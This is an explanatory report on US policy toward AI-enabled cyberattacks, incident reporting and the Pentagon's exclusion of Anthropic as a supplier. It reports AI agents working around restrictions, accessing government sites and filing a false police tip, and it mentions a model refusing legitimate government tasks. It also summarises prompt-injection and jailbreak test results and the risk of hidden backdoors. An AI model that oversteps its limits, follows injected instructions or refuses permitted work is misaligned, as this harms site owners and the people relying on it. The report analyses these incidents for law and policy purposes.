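US law treats a cyberattack that uses AI like any other cyberattack. Prosecutors charge it under hacking and fraud statutes that do not mention AI, and victims report it under the usual incident rules. Most of the changes since June 2026 have been to cyber defense. Federal agencies now have much less time to fix flaws in their software, and a new clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate repairs across the economy.

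### What the official warnings can show

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies, since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. The FBI's main example is ARTEX, a free program that tests a network's defences by attacking it. Criminals were abusing it within weeks of its release in July (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). In the same week as the FBI's warning, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

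Neither agency has published a count of incidents, and the FBI named no victims. The FBI listed 102 internet addresses tied to the attacks, but warned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that a hacker used in October may belong to someone else by December.

ThreatRoundup also cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, so withdrawing the free tool evidently did not stop its spread. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

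Determining how much the AI contributed is even harder. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Investigators recognise an AI agent partly by its speed, for example when it rewrites a failed request at once or opens several accounts within seconds, but an ordinary script can be fast too. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in a server's logs, but an attacker can change that to something like "security-scan". A hacker who asks a chatbot for one piece of malicious code leaves no such trace on the victim's network. Official reports therefore probably give too much weight to tools that leave obvious traces and too little to those that don't.

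iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion Americans lost to investment scams in 2025, about 7 per cent. The FBI said the true figure could be higher because many victims cannot tell that a voice or photograph is fake.

Earlier in 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of devastating attacks were "mere months away", according to USSC's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*. The autumn reports are consistent with a rise in automated attacks, but do not yet show devastating ones. They are good enough to justify faster repairs, which also help against human hackers, but not to estimate what share of attacks depends on AI.

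### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Besides the voluntary review of new models, the June order directed agencies to strengthen the country's defences. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute the fixes. Coordination is useful because AI models can produce far more reports than a small team of volunteers can read, and several companies may unknowingly report the same flaw.

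The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late. It brings together the White House, CISA, and the Treasury and Defense Departments with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that the government did not name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect its data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing flaw-tracking programmes.

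In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, although Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Funding is also in doubt, because the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury also had to consult the NSA, which could use a list of unrepaired flaws in its own hacking. The order does not forbid the government from keeping a reported flaw for that purpose.

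CISA's part has produced something firmer. On 10 June it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which, as Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, explains, makes civilian agencies set repair deadlines by risk. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, lists the four questions an agency has to ask:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
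- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or full control?

Depending on the answers, the agency has three, 14 or 60 days to act, or can wait for the next upgrade. For the worst flaws, it must fix the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet within three calendar days. Agencies previously had 14 to 21 days for most flaws already under attack. CISA shortened the time partly because hackers use AI, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the whole system.

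The directive does not bind hospitals, banks or city water companies. For them, the order directed CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools and services, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but provided no new money for this.

CISA also lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, and federal funding cuts weakened state and local defences that year, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). By September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Even with access to a powerful model, a rural hospital benefits little if it has no staff who can act on the model's findings.

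### Eight days in October

An emergency in October 2026 tested the three-day rule. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine the code of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them privately to PHP's developers. The flaws posed relatively little risk at that stage because few people knew about them.

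News of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready. Even a vague rumour helps attackers, who can use a similar model to repeat the search on the same code. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Publishing a fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A skilled person might need days to turn that comparison into a working attack, and a good AI model may need much less time. After the release, each website's safety depended on whether its owner installed the fixes before somebody attacked.

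Attackers had broken into a researcher's unprotected decoy servers by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The next day, CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with the flaws (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026). An agency that acted on the last day would have been exposed for eight days after the fix came out and at least three days after the first known attacks. Under the old timetable of 14 to 21 days from the order, it could have remained exposed until mid-November.

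The dates also show a limit of the new directive, whose three-day deadline applies mainly to flaws that attackers have already used. The strictest deadline therefore usually starts only after somebody has been attacked. That made sense when attackers were slow and most flaws were never exploited. If models can routinely write an attack within a day of a fix, CISA will have to base its shortest deadline on what an attacker could do. That would mean more emergency repairs for flaws that nobody ever exploits, and rushed repairs can break working systems.

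Gold Eagle could in principle help by getting fixes to large web hosts before the public announcement. But each extra organisation told early adds to the risk of a leak like the one that created the danger in October.

Some repairs will come too late whatever the deadline. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let software take the first containment steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and cutting off infected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards. It also wants a person to approve payments, Constantin reports. Automatic containment makes sense against an attacker that tries new passwords faster than an analyst can read an alert, but a hospital would need to make sure the software cannot lock a nurse out of a patient's records.

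### Which crimes prosecutors can charge

Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It cites three existing statutes and creates no new offence.

Suppose a criminal clones the voice of a hospital's IT manager, phones a junior employee and gets a password. He uses it to enter the hospital's network and has an AI agent encrypt the patient records. Then he phones the finance office in the same voice and persuades a clerk to send $400,000 to a fake supplier.

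| Statute | What prosecutors must prove | In the example | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1028, identity fraud | The defendant knowingly used another person's identifying details, without lawful authority, to commit or help another crime | The manager's name and voice | 5 years, or 15 if the criminal gains $1,000 or more in a year |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendant knowingly sent a program or command and intentionally caused damage without authorisation | Encrypting the records | 10 years |
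| 18 U.S.C. 1343, wire fraud | The defendant meant to cheat someone out of money or property and used electronic communications to do it | The call to the finance office | 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank |

Prosecutors would not need to prove that the attacker used AI. He would face the same charges if he had used a human impressionist and a hand-written program instead. The statutes can therefore still apply as technology changes, but court records are a poor guide to how often criminals use AI, since prosecutors have no reason to prove it.

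The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that prosecutors had already used these statutes against AI-enabled crime before the order, though it names no case. In one such case, which did not involve hacking, New York prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with wire fraud in September 2024. They said he had used automated accounts to stream AI-generated songs billions of times and collected more than $10 million in royalties.

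Intrusions run by AI agents are harder to prosecute, mostly because the attackers are hard to identify and often live abroad. The FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December warning, according to Skinner. No prosecution prompted by the June order appears to have become public by then.

ARTEX's developers are unlikely to be prosecuted. Helping someone commit a crime is an offence only if the helper intends the crime to succeed, and testing a network's defences with its owner's permission is legal. The intent requirement also means that a company whose chatbot wrote part of the malicious code would not normally be guilty of the attack.

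### Who has to report an attack

Investigators learn about attacks largely from victims, many of whom have no duty to report them to the government. Apart from the laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked, reporting duties depend on who the victim is.

| Who reports | To whom | How fast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | Investors, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | In force since December 2023 |
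| Federal civilian agencies | CISA | Usually one hour | In force |
| Banks | Their federal regulator | 36 hours | In force |
| Defence contractors | The Defense Department | 72 hours | In force |
| Other federal contractors with controlled unclassified information | The government | 72 hours | Rules close to final in October |
| Critical infrastructure organisations covered by CIRCIA | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule pending |

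The SEC's rule requires companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but the company can leave out technical details that would hinder its efforts to fix the problem. The attorney general can delay the filing if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

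Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to abolish this requirement, arguing that early publication can help attackers. A ransomware gang had already tried to use the requirement against a victim in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 so that CISA could see a campaign forming and warn the next targets. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) lists four tests from the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, any of which would mean an incident had to be reported: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; significant disruption to operations; or a significant compromise of another company on which the organisation depends.

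Suppose a publicly traded hospital chain discovers at noon on Monday 7 December that an intruder has shut down its booking system, and decides on Thursday that the incident is material. If CIRCIA's rule were in force, the chain would have to report the incident to CISA by noon that Thursday. It would have to tell investors in an SEC filing by Wednesday 16 December. A privately owned chain would have to report to CISA but not file with the SEC.

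For now, the chain does not have to report the attack to CISA, because the agency missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that businesses had objected to the number of companies covered, to a definition that could bring CISA too many reports of minor incidents, and to overlap with other rules. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

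The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. CISA's account of "numerous" AI attacks on states and infrastructure is therefore based mostly on victims who chose to report them.

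CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. Victims use it to report whether an incident involved malware, trickery, hacking techniques or an insider, and what the attacker did. A question about signs of automation would be easy to add, and over time the answers would give officials a better idea of what share of incidents involve AI, even if many victims had to answer "don't know".

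### When nobody ordered the intrusion

All of these rules assume that a person is behind an attack, but in autumn 2026 two leading developers disclosed cases in which no person had meant to attack anything. OpenAI's agents accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to a headline in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

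In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times covered the incident.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to apply when an AI model breaks into a system without anyone intending it to, because the act's main offences require an intentional intrusion or intentional damage. Claude, for example, is not a legal person, so a court would look for the intent of Anthropic's employees, which the law can attribute to the company. An engineer who starts a test intends the model to use the web, but if she does not expect it to break into a government system, she has not intentionally entered that system. The act punishes reckless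 damage only when the intrusion was intentional.

Whether access was unauthorised also depends on whose restriction the model ignored. If Anthropic told Claude to stay off a site and Claude read its public pages anyway, Claude disobeyed its developer but probably did not access the site without authorisation in the legal sense. A federal appeals court took a similar view of public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). If Claude exploited a flaw or used a password it had found, the access was unauthorised, and only intent would remain in question. The Philadelphia form was open to anyone, so sending a tip through it was not hacking. Making a false report to the police is a separate offence, but it generally requires a person who knows the report is false.

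Each incident weakens a company's position, because staff who know that a model tends to break through barriers will find it harder to claim that the next intrusion surprised them. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. It is much less certain that knowing about a risk of intrusion could count as intending to intrude. A prosecutor would want strong evidence before making that argument, such as an email in which a manager accepted that the agent would probably break in.

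Civil law offers more recourse than criminal law because negligence does not require intent. The owner of a damaged system would have to show that the company running the agent failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Evidence might include a test that used the live internet when a simulated copy would have worked, or logs that nobody read for two months. The usual obstacle is the kind and size of the loss. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm between strangers, and the loss may be very small, such as the time a police officer spends on one spam message.

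When Anthropic tests Claude, it is both the developer and the operator, so there is only one company to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a real estate agency asks an AI agent to collect property records, and the agent bypasses a county's login page. The agency chose the task and may have ignored warnings, but the developer built the model and knows far more about how it behaves. Their contract can settle which of them pays, but the county never signed it and could sue both.

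The FTC could also act without proving intent if poor safeguards caused substantial injury or a company made false claims about its agents' limits. The draft SAFE AI Act would simplify the county's case by making developers liable for unintended actions against third parties. That seems fair when a model breaks in unprompted, but less fair when a customer has removed the developer's safeguards.

The reporting rules would not have helped the Philadelphia police. CIRCIA requires the victim to report, and a single false tip would meet none of its four tests. The SEC's rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data, so a listed developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computer may not have to report it. California's law on frontier models requires reports of certain critical safety incidents, but a harmless tip probably would not qualify. A simple remedy would be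 to require whoever runs an agent to tell the owner of an affected system within a few days of discovering what the agent did. The owner could then check for damage that the operator cannot see. The requirement would be of little use unless the operator also kept logs and read them, because the deadline would never start if nobody noticed the intrusion.

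## When can the government shut out an AI supplier as a security risk?

An agency can stop buying from an AI company without any special power, but it needs one to keep the company's products out of other contractors' work or to exclude the company without the procedure a contractor normally gets. Congress and the president created such powers mainly with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, and they fit Chinese models fairly well. In 2026, however, the Defense Department used two of them against Anthropic, an American company, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

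### Three powers to exclude a supplier

The oldest of these powers comes from 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service got into the Defense Department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive, according to the legal website Lawfare. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gave a similar power to other agencies in 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology in US networks come from a 2019 executive order.

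| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) | Commerce Department rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" | A company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or direction |
| What the government can block | Supplies for the Defense Department's national security systems | An agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts | Sales and use in the United States, including by private customers |
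| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same | The technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk |
| Main steps | Consult officials, get a risk assessment, decide in writing and explain the decision to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, then decide in writing | Consult other agencies, notify the company and consider its reply |

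A less intrusive measure might be extra testing or keeping a product off the most sensitive systems. Under section 4713, an agency head can delay the notice if national security urgently requires it, but must then give notice as soon as practicable.

FASCSA also lets a council of officials recommend an exclusion that covers many agencies at once. The first exclusion order to become public, in September 2025, kept products from Acronis, a Swiss software company, out of the intelligence agencies.

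Only the Commerce Department's rules cover private buyers. In 2024 the department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It had to show only that the Russian government could exploit the company's access to customers' computers, not that Kaspersky had spied on anyone. The department could make a similar argument about a Chinese chatbot, but the developer might respond that the emergency powers statute behind the rules protects "informational materials". Courts accepted a similar defense in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

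### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

In a test of indirect prompt injection, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment. When CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

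CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, focused more on capability and censorship. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models. It also found that the model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that CAISI's report presented DeepSeek as a security threat even though CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. Commerce Secretary Lutnick encouraged that reading by announcing the results as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The report's comparison may also favour companies that can add filters on their own servers, although gpt-oss, like DeepSeek, is an open model.

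Hartford's distinction matters legally. Weak resistance to hijacking is a good reason not to give a model access to a payroll system, but it does not show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government sabotaged anything, because hurried safety training could also cause it. The scores also apply only to the versions CAISI tested, and developers have since replaced all of them.

### Using the app and running the weights

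Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends every question to the company's servers in China, where the law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. The Justice Department's limits on data transfers do not cover these transfers. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the app at any time.

A hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own isolated computers avoids both problems, because DeepSeek never sees the questions and cannot alter the hospital's copy or switch it off. CAISI tested downloaded weights, so its figures measure the models' behavior, not the app's handling of data.

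The remaining danger is in the weights themselves. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time when prompts contained nothing political. When a prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 per cent. The increase might be an unplanned side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules, and CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it.

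Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor by inspecting a large model's weights, and tests find one only if someone thinks to try its trigger. The risk therefore depends heavily on the model's task. A downloaded Chinese model that sorts old library records on an isolated computer poses little risk, but the same model could do serious damage if it writes software for a power station.

### Bans in government

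Most official bans do not draw this distinction. The US Navy told its staff in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek at all. Texas banned the app from state devices the same month, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Parts of the Commerce Department had banned it from their devices by March.

Congress went further for the military. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using it in defence work. There are exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The ban depends on who developed the AI, so a contractor can't avoid it by running the weights on an American server. It is less clear whether the ban still applies after an American company modifies the weights, as Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship.

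The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would cover the whole federal government. The council that recommends FASCSA exclusions would list AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception. A public list would be easier to follow than separate bans by each department, but by default it would treat an app and an isolated copy of a model alike. The bill does not appear to have become law and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

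### The dispute with Anthropic

The facts of Anthropic's case come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Department had cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

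That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

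Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

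After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on sections 3252 and 4713.

### What each side argued

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for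 an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how the military used Claude in one operation.

A commander has good reason to worry that a private supplier might refuse service during a war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. A country that relies on a private system in war needs to know beforehand whether the owner can refuse such a request.

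Anthropic answered that it delivers a finished model to the department or a contractor, and afterwards can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's systems. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

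The government then stopped relying on remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models and that the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. Testing might not rule out sabotage, since a developer could in principle hide a behaviour that testers never trigger. But this applies to every AI supplier, including those the Pentagon still uses.

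### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a section 4713 exclusion.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Left the section 4713 exclusion in force while the case continued |
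| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one |

In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Defense Department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it in June.

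In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 is about covert acts by adversaries, such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. It had not discussed any less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

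Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after the formal decision, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin also cited reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

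The D.C. Circuit took a very different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He wrote that the dispute over an operation left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed, and that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

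The facts support this less firmly than the majority suggests. In a 2025 incident that the government cited in California, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but the incident shows that a model's training can stop it from doing a legitimate government task even if nobody intends this.

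The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that prompt notice after the decision and a fair chance to contest it were enough, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. It focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in words quoted by *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

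Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". But the majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that what Congress said when it passed the act is a better guide to its purpose than a dictionary.

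The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers. A company might, for example, sell the army mapping software under a licence that forbids its use for surveillance inside the United States, and the software might block such searches. The company has hidden nothing, and the army can buy another product. Henderson warned that, under that reading, such a company is a supply chain risk as soon as the department finds the restriction unreasonable. Suppliers would then have a reason to drop their restrictions or avoid defence work.

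### Where the case stands

The Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation and from Hegseth's wider boycott, so a contractor may still use Claude in its civilian business. The ruling also bars several civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's order, but any agency can still choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

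Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

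### Assurance under NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure that neither a company nor an adversary can disable or alter an AI system the military relies on, which the memorandum calls assurance. They must also end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct against the memorandum's policies.

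An agency can meet much of the assurance requirement by keeping its own copy of a model on its servers. According to the evidence in the California case, the military's version of Claude already worked this way. An ordinary subscription would be harder to defend, because the developer can change the model or close the account. Contracts can help by requiring notice of changes and continued access to older versions.

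Neither approach guarantees that a model will do what a commander asks. The developer shapes its behaviour in training, before delivery, and a model that has learned to refuse certain tasks may refuse them in an emergency. The agency has to test for such refusals or ask the developer for a differently trained version.

The contract provision is milder than a supply chain designation because ending one company's contract does not stop other contractors from using its products. It is also vaguer, since a developer cannot easily tell how many disagreements make a pattern or whether public criticism would count. A developer that loses a contract could not sue under the memorandum itself and would have to rely on procurement law or the Constitution.

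### Civil liberties and the government's reply

Groups that often disagree about politics supported Anthropic, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. One of their concerns was free speech. A supplier that sees a competitor lose its defence business after criticising the government may keep quiet, even if a court later rules for the competitor. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they came back into force.

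The other concern is surveillance that is already legal. Agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from brokers without a warrant, and until recently they rarely had enough analysts to examine everyone in it. An AI system could combine location records, social media posts and purchases into a profile of every person who attended a protest. Neither NSPM-11, which forbids unlawful surveillance, nor a contract that allows "all lawful uses" would prevent this if the law permits each step.

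The government replies that elected officials should set these limits, and that voters cannot hold Amodei accountable. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If each supplier set its own restrictions, systems that commanders use together could also follow different rules. This is a strong argument against letting companies make military policy, but the department could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk. The department's best answer is that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin pointed out that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary contracting rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

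Congress could remove part of the dispute by limiting government surveillance. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data without a court order. The Senate never voted on it.
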